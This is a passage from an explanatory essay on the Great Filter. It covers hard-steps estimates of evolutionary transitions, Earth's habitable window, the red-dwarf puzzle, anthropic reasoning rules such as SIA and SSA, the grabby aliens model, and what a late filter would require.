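| Caldeira and Kasting: C4 plants starve | 0.9 | 4.7 | 1 to 18 |
| Round figure in many hard-steps studies | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1 to 17 |
| Ozaki and Reinhard: oxygen runs out; Leconte and colleagues: runaway greenhouse | 1.1 | 3.8 | 1 to 15 |
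| Haqq-Misra and Wolf: strong weathering, 10 ppm limit | 1.35 | 3.1 | 1 to 13 |
| Graham and colleagues: plants overheat at 65°C | 1.86 | 2.3 | 1 to 10 |
| The sun's remaining steady life | 5 | 0.8 | 1 to 4 |

If Carter had used Lovelock and Whitfield's 1982 figure for the habitable window in his 1983 paper, he would have got the several tens of hard steps he had expected.

Graham and colleagues start the window slightly earlier and get 2.4, so they suggest two or three hard steps instead of four or five. But as the last column shows, almost doubling Earth's habitable future barely changes the odds between four hard steps and two. With a billion years left, four steps make our date of arrival about 1.3 times as likely as two steps do. With 1.86 billion years left, the two hypotheses fit about equally well.

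A longer window also makes it slightly harder to treat the origin of life as a hard step. With two hard steps and 1.86 billion years left, Waltham's test rejects a hard origin only if life started within about 80 million years of the window opening. The limit falls to about 27 million years with five hard steps and one billion years left, and nobody can date the origin of life precisely enough to check either limit.

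Zhu and colleagues apply the longer window to Kipping's comparison of fast and slow origins of life. If the carbon in the 4.1-billion-year-old zircon came from living things, the odds for a fast origin rise to about 10 to 1, the usual threshold for strong evidence. The odds were already 8.7 to 1 under the assumption that 0.9 billion years remained, so crossing the threshold means very little.

### Fewer hard steps are not easier steps

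Graham and colleagues suggest that fewer hard steps could make intelligent life more common, but that even one hard step could make it extremely rare. The length of the habitable window can't tell us which is right. When all *n* steps are hard, the likelihood of the dates is *n*!/*Lⁿ*, so a longer window *L* lowers it by the same factor whether the steps typically take a trillion years or a trillion trillion. When the steps are easy, a longer window hardly lowers the likelihood, because nearly every planet would complete them in either window.

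With three steps, extending the window from 5.2 to 6.06 billion years multiplies the likelihood of the hard hypotheses by (5.2/6.06)³, or about 0.63. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' published three-step case, only 0.22 per cent of the probability was on rates that would give a planet like Earth more than a 1 per cent chance of success. Multiplying the remaining probability by 0.63 and renormalising raises that share to about 0.35 per cent.

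The effect on our outlook is just as small. In the same case, the published figures give a 70 per cent probability that the past steps were hard enough to explain a silent universe by themselves. At worst, the longer window would reduce the weight of the hypotheses on which they were that hard by 37 per cent and leave the others unchanged, lowering the 70 per cent to about 60. An initial 1 per cent probability of a closed future would then rise to 1.7 per cent instead of 1.4.

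A longer window would matter more if it convinced someone that there were fewer steps, because each extra step is another chance for the past to contain something extremely improbable. On the published figures, the probability that the past explains the silence is 89 per cent with four steps and 32 per cent with two. The initial 1 per cent would rise to 1.1 per cent with four steps and 3.1 per cent with two. But the longer window is weak evidence for two steps over four, so biologists are more likely than climate modellers to settle the number of steps.

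### How long would be long enough?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that their conclusion would fail if Earth stayed habitable for far longer than scientists now expect. A rough estimate of how much longer, based on their three-step figures, assumes that the weight on reasonably likely success stays fixed while the remaining weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*L*³, where *L* is the length of the habitable window. Reasonably likely success would then rise from 0.22 per cent of the total probability to 10 per cent with a window of about 19 billion years, and to 50 per cent with a window of about 40 billion.

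The second figure is probably too low because the calculation treats all three steps as hard in every rival hypothesis. In some of these hypotheses only one step is hard, and their weight shrinks only in proportion to 1/*L*. If we include them and allow no expected wait above 10¹⁰ billion years, the first figure stays near 20 billion but the second rises to roughly 90 billion.

Earth can't stay habitable for nearly that long, because the sun will run out of hydrogen in its core in about five billion years. Even if Earth stayed habitable until then, the share on reasonably likely success would rise only from 0.22 to about 1.2 per cent. So no discovery about Earth's future climate could overturn the result by itself. The chosen upper limit on how long an evolutionary step could take has a far greater effect.

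### A window that opened late

The start of the window is as uncertain as its end. If complex cells, animals or humans needed oxygen to evolve, the window for them should start only once there was enough of it. Each row of the table starts the window when a different form of life might have become possible. The middle row uses the date that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose when they tested a late window.

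| Window opens when there is enough oxygen for | Opening date (Ga) | Best *n* with 1.0 Gyr left | Best *n* with 1.86 Gyr left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| The ancestors of land vertebrates | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Humans | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

These figures cover only the steps that needed the oxygen. The origin of life and photosynthesis came earlier, so they need a separate window.

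If the window opened only when humans could breathe the air, we did not arrive late. In the model Ozaki and Reinhard used, oxygen falls sharply a little over a billion years from now, so we came less than a third of the way through the oxygen-rich period. They estimate that astronomers on another planet could easily detect Earth's oxygen for only 20 to 30 per cent of the 7.4 billion years that Earth has liquid water.

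Carter noted that if the habitable window opened less than a billion years ago and has five billion years left, the estimated number of hard steps would fall to about zero.

A value below one means that humans came sooner than we would expect if even one step after the opening had been hard. This removes Carter's reason for thinking that the last step was hard, but it is weak evidence that the step was easy. Suppose the window opened 0.42 billion years ago and will close in a billion years. The best-fitting expected wait for human intelligence is then about half a billion years, but it makes our date of arrival only 1.3 times as likely as an expected wait of a trillion trillion years does. With 1.86 billion years left, the factor is 2. Neither factor is large enough to outweigh a good reason to think that human intelligence was a fluke.

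### Why don't we live around a red star?

Planets orbiting red dwarfs may have habitable windows far longer than Earth's. These small, dim stars, also called M dwarfs, make up about three-quarters of all stars, and many have rocky planets at the right distance for liquid water. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that a typical red dwarf lasts about a trillion years, roughly 200 times as long as Earth's window.

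In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing *n* steps grows as *Lⁿ*, where *L* is the length of the habitable window. A planet with a window 200 times as long would be 40,000 times as likely to produce observers with two hard steps, and 1.6 billion times as likely with four, provided the steps were still hard on that timescale. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the advantage at between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, depending on the number of steps. If red-dwarf planets suited life as well as Earth does, almost all observers would live on them.

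Kipping named this puzzle in *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021). It is much less of a puzzle if intelligent life arises quickly, because planets around yellow stars would then have enough time too. The only surprise would be that we don't live around the most common kind of star. If intelligence usually takes very long to evolve, the extra time matters, and Kipping estimated that the chance of finding ourselves around a yellow star would be about 1 in 100.

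The hard-steps model therefore depends on red dwarfs being bad places for complex life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this and predict that something makes them less habitable than Earth by a factor of more than 10,000. Evidence that many red-dwarf planets have stable, Earth-like conditions would count against the model.

Researchers disagree about how surprising it is that we orbit a yellow star. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf (2017), in *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star*, concluded that our position might be a slight statistical anomaly of a kind that regularly happens by chance. Kipping later reported that their calculation scaled its probabilities incorrectly.

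Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, reached a much stronger conclusion by combining the fact that our star is yellow with the fact that we live in roughly the first 0.1 per cent of the time in which stars will shine. He simulated a million stars from their births until the last burned out, more than ten trillion years from now. He counted how many could host observers at each moment, assuming that observers need at least three billion years to evolve.

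The two facts, that we live so early and that our star is yellow, fitted about 1,600 times better if stars below some minimum mass never host observers than if every star can and we are lucky. Short habitable windows alone did 33 times worse than a minimum mass, because they could explain only why we live so early. Kipping prefers to combine the two explanations, limiting every planet's window to ten billion years, roughly how long some geologists expect a planet like Earth to stay geologically active. In that case, stars with less than about a third of the sun's mass probably have no observers, which excludes about two-thirds of all stars.

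The figure of 1,600 is less decisive than it looks, because the "luck" explanation it is measured against includes habitable windows that last for trillions of years. Short windows alone fit the facts about 49 times better than luck does (1,600 divided by 33). They would also remove most of the conflict with the hard-steps model. A planet that stays habitable for ten billion years has about twice as long as Earth, so its advantage over Earth would be a factor of only about 4 with two hard steps and 16 with four.

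Brewer and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from a simpler formula, in which the likelihood of a hypothesis is the share of all observers that it places around sun-like stars. A hypothesis that puts half of all observers around red dwarfs has half the likelihood of one that puts none there. A hypothesis that puts 10,000 times as many around red dwarfs as around sun-like stars has about one ten-thousandth the likelihood. They conclude that red dwarfs probably don't host the large majority of life but could host about as much as sun-like stars do, perhaps mostly in the distant future. They also point out that the formula counts individuals, so we might live around a yellow star because civilisations there have larger populations, even if there are fewer of them.

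The milder conclusion seems better, because the position of one species is good evidence that red dwarfs don't host nearly all observers but much weaker evidence that they host none.

There are also physical reasons to doubt that red-dwarf planets are good places for life. Young red dwarfs can take up to a billion years to stabilize, and they give off ultraviolet light and flares that could strip away a planet's atmosphere. Kipping reports that James Webb Space Telescope observations of the two innermost planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 are consistent with bare rock, while those of TRAPPIST-1e, which is farther out, are still inconclusive.

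Trillion-year windows matter less for the silence than for the puzzle of our own position, because the universe is only 13.8 billion years old and no planet has yet had a trillion years to produce a civilisation. A planet habitable for ten billion years would have had about 2.4 times as long as Earth has had so far, making it about 14 times as likely to have completed three hard steps by now. If such planets were common, the filter would have to be somewhat stricter to explain the silence, but a factor of 14 is small compared with the twenty or so orders of magnitude the filter already has to cover.

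Red dwarf planets might also have long habitable windows that go unused, for example if expanding civilisations took over most planets before the slower planets produced observers. Kipping tested a simple version of this idea, in which no new observers arise anywhere after a certain date. This version did about half as well as short planetary windows, because it too leaves the colour of our star unexplained.

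## What our own existence adds

Most of the estimates so far correct for the selection effect but draw no other conclusion from our existence. Other rules draw further conclusions from it, and under one of them, the past steps were probably fairly easy and a large part of the filter is still to come.

### Three rules and two worlds

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. A civilisation like ours arises once in the first and a million times in the second. All these civilisations have the same number of people and know about as much as we do, so nobody can tell which world they live in.

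The simplest rule gives no weight to our existence. Both worlds were certain to contain someone in our position, so the odds stay even.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives a hypothesis more weight the more observers like us it predicts. The second world has a million times as many, so the odds become a million to one in its favour.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we had been drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, called the reference class. If the class contains only people in civilisations at our stage, everyone in it is like us in both worlds, so the odds stay even. But suppose the class contains all observers, and the lone civilisation in the first world later has a million descendants for every person alive at our stage, while none of the civilisations in the second world gets any further. Then about one observer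 in a million is like us in the first world, compared with all of them in the second.

| Rule | Chance that we live in the world with a million civilisations |
|---|---|
| No weight for our existence | 50% |
| SSA, counting only people at our stage | 50% |
| SSA, counting the descendants too | 99.9999% |
| SIA | 99.9999% |

### Grace's argument for a late filter

Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, used SIA to argue that much of the filter is probably still ahead of us. Grace compared three possible worlds with the filter in different places. In a version with invented numbers, each world has a trillion suitable planets, one of which produces a visible expansion. In the first world, life hardly ever starts. In the second, life is common but hardly ever becomes intelligent. In each of these worlds, two civilisations reach our stage and one expands. In the third, a billion civilisations reach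 our stage and only one expands.

If the three worlds were equally likely to begin with, SIA weights them in the ratio 2 to 2 to a billion. We would almost certainly live in the third, where a civilisation like ours has a one in a billion chance of expanding.

The same reasoning changes the update formula for a closed future, *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*), where *p* is the chance that the past alone explains the silence. Under SIA, each hypothesis gains weight in proportion to *a*, the chance that a suitable planet reaches our stage. The past can explain the silence only if *a* is tiny, so SIA takes away nearly all the weight of the hypotheses that make up *p*. The formula becomes

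*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*pr*)

where *r* is the average value of *a* among those hypotheses, divided by its average among all hypotheses.

Suppose *a* is equally likely to be 10⁻²⁰, which is small enough to explain the silence, or 0.01. Then *p* is 0.5, and without SIA the probability of a closed future rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. With SIA, *r* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the probability of an *open* future falls to about one in 10¹⁶.

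This result is so extreme partly because the example allows only two kinds of future. If *a* is 0.01 and there are 10²⁰ suitable planets, 10¹⁸ civilisations reach our stage, and a closed future has to stop practically all of them. Someone who finds that hard to believe can start with a much lower *q*, but *q* would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁸ for an open future to remain more likely.

### What SIA does to the hard steps

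Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also ran their model of evolutionary steps with SIA, weighting each combination of expected waits by its chance of producing intelligent life on a planet like Earth. This ruled out extremely slow steps and left high probability only on rates that reliably lead to intelligence.

SIA multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the chance that every step happens in time, which undoes the earlier correction for the selection effect. In the example of a single step that happened 2 billion years into a window of 5 billion, an expected wait of 2 billion years now fits the date nearly two billion times better than one of 10¹⁰ billion years, whereas before the two fit equally well.

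Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set SIA aside because it would make us practically certain that the universe is enormous or infinite, even without evidence from astronomy. It would also give high probability to bizarre theories that predict enough observers, such as a theory that every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes", and it would undermine any scientific result that implied fewer observers. They add that philosophers still understand SIA poorly.

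Applying SIA to the number of observers in a fixed volume of space partly answers the first objection, because the size of the universe then doesn't affect the comparison. This is enough for questions about the filter, but it doesn't help with theories in which the same volume contains extra observers.

Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, assumed that there are many universes with different physical constants, and that we are more likely to live in those with more observers. The hard-steps model did badly under these assumptions because it implied that most observers live in universes unlike ours. But several models in which oxygen delayed evolution failed the same test, so the result doesn't favour the oxygen explanation, the main rival to hard steps.

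### Objections on both sides

Grace's three worlds leave out time. *SIA won't doom you* objects that we know roughly how old the galaxy is, and that every argument about the filter depends on this. If most civilisations reached our stage only recently, none would have had time to spread, and the sky would be empty even without a late filter. This is a fair criticism of the simple model, but adding dates does not remove the problem, as Olson and Ord's calculation below shows.

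Simulations pose a more awkward problem, because an expanding civilisation might have enough computing power to simulate huge numbers of people with experiences like ours. If those people count as observers like us, the worlds with the most such observers are ones where some civilisations expanded, and SIA would no longer favour a filter that stops nearly everyone. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* develops this objection, but still concludes that SIA counts heavily against a very large early filter. The objection offers little comfort, because if it holds, we are probably living in a simulation that someone could switch off.

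Someone who prefers SSA has to choose a reference class, and there is no agreed way to do it. SSA also leads to the doomsday argument, a case for humanity ending fairly soon that doesn't depend on evidence about aliens. Suppose about 100 billion people have lived so far, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A randomly chosen person is a thousand times more likely to be among the first 100 billion if the total is 200 billion, so SSA shifts the odds towards the shorter future by a factor of a thousand. SIA also shifts the odds towards the longer future by a factor of a thousand, because it contains a thousand times as many people, and the two effects cancel.

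Many people find SIA attractive for this reason, but it produces its own doomsday argument when applied to the filter. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* notes that SSA gives a similar result in that case. The Lifeboat Foundation's page *Katja Grace* describes a thesis in which Grace reached the same conclusion under SIA, SSA and a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, which counts only the chance that someone somewhere has exactly our evidence. Under all three, future steps are harder than we would otherwise think, though how much harder depends on the other assumptions.

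### When civilisations spread between galaxies

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, replaced Grace's three worlds with a model of the whole universe. Civilisations like ours appear at random, at a rate γ for a given volume and time. A fraction *b* of them, the future pass probability, start to expand in every direction at a speed *v* and fill every galaxy they reach. The share of space that is still empty today is then

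e^(−γ*bv*³*s*)

where *v* is a fraction of the speed of light, and *s* is a constant that adds up all the places and times from which an expansion could have reached us.

We live in empty space, so under SIA the weight of a hypothesis is proportional to γ times this share. A higher γ means more civilisations like ours, but if γ is too high, expanding civilisations fill the universe before any like ours can appear. Olson and Ord gave γ a log-uniform prior because its value is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude. Adding up the weight over all values of γ leaves a factor of 1/(*bv*³*s*). SIA therefore multiplies the prior for *b* by 1/*b* and the prior for *v* by 1/*v*³.

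The date of our arrival affects only *s*, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Grace's conclusion therefore still follows when we allow for time, unless civilisations have become possible so recently that even the highest plausible γ would leave space mostly empty.

How bad the factor of 1/*b* is depends on how small the prior allows *b* to be. The table shows the factor's effect on log-uniform priors for *b* with an upper limit of 1 and different lower limits.

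| Lowest value allowed for *b* | Average *b* before SIA | Average *b* after SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 21% | 4.7% |
| 0.0001 | 11% | 0.09% |

The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives little cause for worry to someone who was already sure that at least one civilisation in ten gets through any filter still ahead, but someone who wasn't sure ends up with an estimate near the bottom of the range they considered possible.

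Olson and Ord show that the factor applies separately to every independent obstacle that all civilisations face. If *b* is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance that survivors choose to expand, SIA lowers our estimates of both. So we can't avoid the bad news by supposing that most civilisations choose not to expand. If humanity did begin to expand, that evidence would exactly cancel the factor of 1/*b*, but by then the estimate would no longer be useful to us.

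The effect on speed is even larger. Someone who thought the practical speed limit was equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent of the speed of light should become about 99.9 per cent sure that it is 10 per cent. Olson and Ord treat this as a test. If very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, something must be wrong with SIA or their model, and the prediction about human survival loses its support as well.

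But the test works only if astronomers could easily have missed other expansions. By Olson and Ord's formula, a search that would detect every expansion whose light has reached us, but found none, would restore the original estimate of speed. Even a search that would detect only a tenth of them, and found none, would cut the odds for the slower speed from 729 to 1 to about 7.5 to 1. Olson and Ord leave open how much existing surveys would have noticed. No search of this kind changes the estimate of *b*, because finding no expansions limits only the product of γ and *b*, and a smaller *b* always allows for more civilisations like ours.

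### A deadline set by grabby aliens

Olson and Ord reason from the number of civilisations like ours, while Hanson and colleagues start from the date of our arrival. If planets around long-lived stars are habitable, that date is as puzzling as the colour of our star. They calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

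They propose a deadline for civilisations like ours to appear. "Grabby" civilisations expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there. If these civilisations will soon fill the universe, a civilisation like ours has to appear early or not at all. The deadline would therefore make an early arrival normal among civilisations of our kind, although a future event cannot have caused ours.

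The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from a different observation:

- The chance that a grabby civilisation has arisen in a given region grows as time to the power *n*. They get *n* from the number of hard steps in Earth's history.
- A time constant fixes how soon these civilisations arise. They get it by treating our own date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin.
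- All grabby civilisations expand at the same speed. They get it from the fact that we see none.

The third estimate relies on a selection effect. By the time civilisations like ours appear, grabby ones should already control a third to a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we would see them covering large patches of our sky, but fast ones arrive so soon after their light that they have already taken most of the places from which anyone could see them. An empty sky therefore suggests that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

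To estimate *n*, the number of hard steps, they divide Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years into equal gaps, as the hard-steps model does on average. A gap of 1.1 billion years, the habitable time Earth has left, implies 3.9 hard steps. A gap of 0.4 billion years, the time before life appeared, implies 12.5. They use 6 as a middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible. The table gives the middle half of the predictions for two of their cases.

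| | *n* = 6, half the speed of light | *n* = 12, three-quarters of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the universe when grabby civilisations begin (Gyr) | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Time from then until they meet another (Gyr) | 0.5 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

With a higher *n*, grabby civilisations begin closer together in time, meet sooner and end up with fewer galaxies each. They are less needed to explain the date of our appearance if *n* is low. If there were only two or three hard steps, as a longer habitable future for Earth would suggest, and planets rarely lasted longer than ten billion years, that date would not be very surprising, and the main argument for a deadline would disappear.

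*Life Without Hard Steps?* puts the rate at about one grabby civilisation per million galaxies. An average galaxy in the model has about a hundred million stars, so roughly one star in 10¹⁴ would produce a visible expansion. This is a much weaker filter than the one star in 10²² that the empty sky seemed to require. The filter can be weaker because, if expansions travel almost as fast as their own light, an empty sky does not show that the visible universe contains none.

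The model estimates how often grabby civilisations arise, which depends on the product of *a* and *b*, but it doesn't separately estimate our own chances of expanding. It does link those chances to the number of quiet civilisations, those that never expand. If *n* is 6, we should expect another civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if more than ten thousand stay quiet for every one that expands. To expect one that is active now, the ratio must exceed ten million, assuming quiet civilisations last a million years. An alien radio signal would therefore be bad news, because it would suggest that *b* is low. Hanson and colleagues note that SIA also favours a high ratio of quiet civilisations to grabby ones, which agrees with Olson and Ord.

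### Cook's replication

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Cook, 2022) rebuilds the model with eight uncertain parameters and tests it under several observer rules. Cook updated on three facts: we belong to a civilisation at our stage, it arose about 4.5 billion years into a habitable window of 5.5 billion, and we see no grabby civilisations. The table shows the resulting chance that we are alone in the observable universe, for three priors about how easily intelligent life arises. The SSA ranges cover two reference classes: all observers, and only those in civilisations that have not expanded.

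| Prior | Alone, under SIA | Alone, under SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | below 0.1% | 64 to 68% |
| Balanced | below 0.1% | 85 to 89% |
| Pessimistic | below 0.1% | 92 to 95% |

Depending on which rule we choose, the same data and model leave us either nearly certain that other civilisations exist or strongly suspecting that none do. Cook prefers to avoid the choice by asking which world we should bet on, an approach called anthropic decision theory. The answer depends on what we value. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare should act as if many other civilisations will expand, while someone who cares about average welfare should act as if there are probably none within our reach.

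Under SIA, the early steps can still be hard, as they are in the best-fitting world in Cook's simulations. That world has five hard steps, each with an expected wait of about 75 billion years. About 7,000 grabby civilisations arise in a region the size of the observable universe. These are 2.5 per cent of the civilisations that reach our stage, which implies a total of about 280,000. If the region has 10²⁰ suitable planets, the early filter covers more than fourteen orders of magnitude, and the late filter fewer than two. The late filter is this small partly because Cook never let *b* fall below 1 per cent. With a wider range, SIA would have moved more of the filter into our future.

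Cook's SSA results contradict the conclusion of Hanson and colleagues, whose reasoning also resembles SSA. Cook attributes the conflict to a change of reference class. Hanson and colleagues estimated *n* by treating us as typical of observers on planets that last about as long as Earth, but then found us surprisingly early among observers on *all* planets. Among observers on planets like Earth, we aren't very early, because nearly all of them will appear within about 50 billion years, before star formation dies out. If we instead compare ourselves with observers everywhere, our position is evidence that there were few hard steps or that long-lived planets are barren.

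In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022), Hanson replies that this repeats the original point that, without a deadline, one has to accept few hard steps or short-lived planets. Cook's main priors already favoured both, with a typical upper limit of about ten billion years on a planet's habitable life, although the median planet's star lasts about 5,000 billion. When Cook raised the typical limit to 500 billion years, the chance that we are alone fell to about 60 per cent.

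Cook conceded that the prior should have included other evidence about the number of steps, but also pointed out that a deadline explains less than it seems to. Suppose planets first became habitable when the universe was 5 billion years old, and the deadline comes at 20 billion. Some planets would then have 15 billion years, about three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, each of these planets would be 3⁶, or 729, times as likely as Earth to produce a civilisation in time. Hanson and colleagues ran into a related problem, because in their calculations the sun formed surprisingly late unless *n* is about four or less, or life began around an older star and travelled here.

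Cook has the stronger argument on one point. A deadline can explain why we don't live trillions of years from now, but it can't fully explain why our planet is so young. The fact that we orbit a yellow dwarf suggests that red dwarfs are bad places for complex life. If they are, we can explain why we live so early without any aliens.

### Later criticism

Counting civilisations instead of people is also a choice. A civilisation that fills a million galaxies could have vastly more members than one at our stage, so if we are typical *people*, we should expect to belong to one. Hanson and colleagues avoid this by counting each civilisation once, at its origin. *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* objects that humanity is not a natural thing to sample, and Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, also uses reasoning about observers to argue against the model. A letter in *Inference* doubts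 that there is a class to count, because if evolution took as quirky a path to humans as the letter argues, we may be the only example of "advanced life".

Hanson's *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* (2024) answers criticisms from two astronomers. David Kipping objected that nobody knows whether there were any hard steps, that barren red dwarfs would more simply explain when we appeared, and that no experiment could refute the claim that aliens travel at close to the speed of light. Avi Loeb added that such speeds would need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson replied that he inferred the high speed from the empty sky rather than assuming it, and that engineers already have promising designs for travel at 15 per cent of the speed of light.

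That inference fails if expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that self-running machines could spread without using enough energy to change how a galaxy looks. Seeing no frontier would then be weak evidence about whether anyone is expanding, or how fast. Hanson and colleagues had allowed for this. We could no longer infer the speed of expansion from the sky, but the rest of their model would still work if we would notice being inside someone else's territory.

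Kipping suggests that intelligence may be almost inevitable on a planet like ours, given a few billion years, and that civilisations hardly ever expand. This would put nearly all the filter after our present stage, which Hanson considers very bad news for our future. He finds it easier to believe in a huge try-once step early in the history of life, in which life starts often but almost always gets stuck in a form that can't develop further.

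## What remains for the future, and whether AI fits

On Kipping's view, nearly all of the filter is still ahead of humanity. If the past steps were very hard, the silence gives us little extra to fear. The update formula, *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*), converts either view into a probability of a closed future. Here *q* is the probability someone gave a closed future before considering the silence, and *p* is the probability that the past steps alone explain the silence.

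### Starting from one per cent

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that the observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars. If the past steps succeed on fewer than one planet in 10²⁴, we should expect to be alone even if every civilisation at our stage goes on to expand. The probability that their model gives to a success rate below 10⁻²⁴ can therefore serve as *p*. The table starts with *q* at 1 per cent and uses their published probabilities from before and after they accounted for the dates of the steps.

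| Past steps in the model | *p* before the dates | Closed future | *p* after the dates | Closed future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.06 | 14% | 0.32 | 3.1% |
| Three | 0.16 | 5.9% | 0.70 | 1.4% |
| Four | 0.29 | 3.4% | 0.89 | 1.1% |

With three steps and no dates, the silence raises the probability of the worry from 1 per cent to 5.9 per cent. Including the dates lowers it to 1.4 per cent, because they rule out nearly all the histories in which the steps happen quickly.

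This drop makes the fossil record look more informative than it is. Before it includes the dates, the model gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of waiting time, down to a few minutes. Hardly anyone thought that complex cells typically evolve within minutes or hours. Someone who had already ruled that out would have started with a higher *p*, and the dates would have made less difference.

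### Which assumptions move the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the three-step result.

| Assumption | *p* | Closed future |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, published weights after the dates | 0.70 | 1.4% |
| Earth stays habitable 0.9 billion years longer | 0.60 or more | at most 1.7% |
| Two steps instead of three | 0.32 | 3.1% |
| *q* is 10% instead of 1% | 0.70 | 14% |
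| No step has an expected wait above 10¹⁰ billion years | about 0.02 | about 34% |
| The past steps were almost certainly easy | 0.01 | 50% |

Nearly doubling the time Earth has left adds at most 0.3 of a percentage point. The limit on how long a step could take matters far more. The published weights seem to allow for much longer waits than the paper's stated limit of 10¹⁰ billion years, so the reassuring 1.4 per cent applies only if one thinks some evolutionary steps could take even longer than that. The self-indication assumption (SIA) would remove most of the reassurance in any case, because it gives more weight to hypotheses in which the past steps were easy.

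The formula also treats past and future as independent. Verendel and Häggström (2015) dropped this assumption in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*. They split the path to a visible civilisation into three steps, each with its own probability: a planet develops simple life, simple life leads to a civilisation like ours, and that civilisation becomes visible across the universe. They then calculated how discovering simple life on another planet would change the expected value of the third probability.

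When they treated the three chances as independent, the discovery was bad news under both a uniform prior and a log-uniform prior that went down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But when they assumed that all three chances were equal, so that a universe is either good or bad at producing complexity, the discovery became good news, because finding life would suggest that the later steps are easier in our universe too.

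Under that last prior, a hard past is also a bad sign for the future. If there are 10²² planets and all three chances are equal, the silence implies that each is at most about one in 20 million, including the one still ahead of us. Verendel and Häggström consider this prior too extreme, which seems right, since the chemistry that starts life has no obvious connection with whether a civilisation survives its own inventions. But their result shows that a hard past is reassuring only if the past and future chances are at least fairly independent.

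### If the past was easy

Mills and colleagues predict that, if there were no hard steps, signs of technology will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. In a note added to *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies that their view needs a very large try-once step, which would then have to lie ahead of us unless visible expansion is impossible.

The 50 per cent chance of a closed future in the last row of the table would be worrying, but it applies only if someone is nearly certain that the past was easy. Suppose instead that someone gives equal chances to an easy past, with *p* at 0.01, and the three-step model, with *p* at 0.70. Out of 10,000 universes, about 3,600 would be silent, and only 100 of those would have closed futures. The probability of a closed future is then 2.8 per cent, much closer to 1.4 than to 50.

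The absence of visible civilisations is also evidence about the past. An easy past with an open future would almost always produce them, so their absence cuts the probability of an easy past from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. Even someone who started out 90 per cent sure of an easy past would end up giving a closed future only an 11 per cent chance.

Hanson's argument can therefore be used in either direction. People who can't believe that a single barrier stops every civilisation should doubt that the steps that led to us were easy.

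Critics of the Great Filter question the evidence for it. In a preprint, Mills and colleagues called the filter "hypothetical (and dubiously justified)", though they cut the phrase before publication. One of them, Jason Wright, had earlier stressed how little astronomers have searched. If there is an even chance that we would overlook large expansions, the chance of a closed future given an easy past falls from 50 per cent to 2 per cent.

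This is a good answer if the critics can defend the even chance. If the past was easy and the future is open, there could be a huge number of expansions. We could easily miss one, but we could miss them all only if they shared a trait that made them hard to see, such as using very little energy. Failed radio searches are not evidence of such a trait, and the surveys of waste heat count against at least the most wasteful kinds of expansion.

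### What a late filter would have to do

If one in a hundred of 10²⁰ suitable planets reaches our stage, a late filter has to stop practically all of the resulting 10¹⁸ civilisations. A disaster that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave 10¹⁶, so Sandberg and colleagues think it would do little to explain the silence. Hanson considers it possible, though unlikely, that only one civilisation in a million avoids nuclear war or ecological collapse, which would still leave 10¹².

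For comparison, Wilman and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance that humanity will be destroyed within a century. This would be a terrible risk for us, but as a filter it would hardly reduce the number of civilisations.

The same barrier would also have to work on species with very different bodies, histories and politics. Hanson makes this objection to the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who suggested that civilisations either destroy themselves or lose interest in territory and aggression. Some might well, but Hanson sees no reason to expect that nearly all would.

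A late filter must also act quickly. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) describes how a small but constant risk could eventually end almost every civilisation. In one example, a million people each have a one in a billion chance per year of ending their civilisation. Half of all such civilisations then end within about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ lasts 56,000 years.

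But a civilisation might need far less than 56,000 years to spread beyond the reach of a single disaster. If civilisations could do so in 1,000 years, about 37 per cent would escape in time. To stop all but one of 10¹⁸ civilisations, the risk would have to be about 4 per cent a year over 1,000 years, or about 19 per cent a year over 200 years. The damage would also have to be permanent, because survivors who rebuilt could try again.

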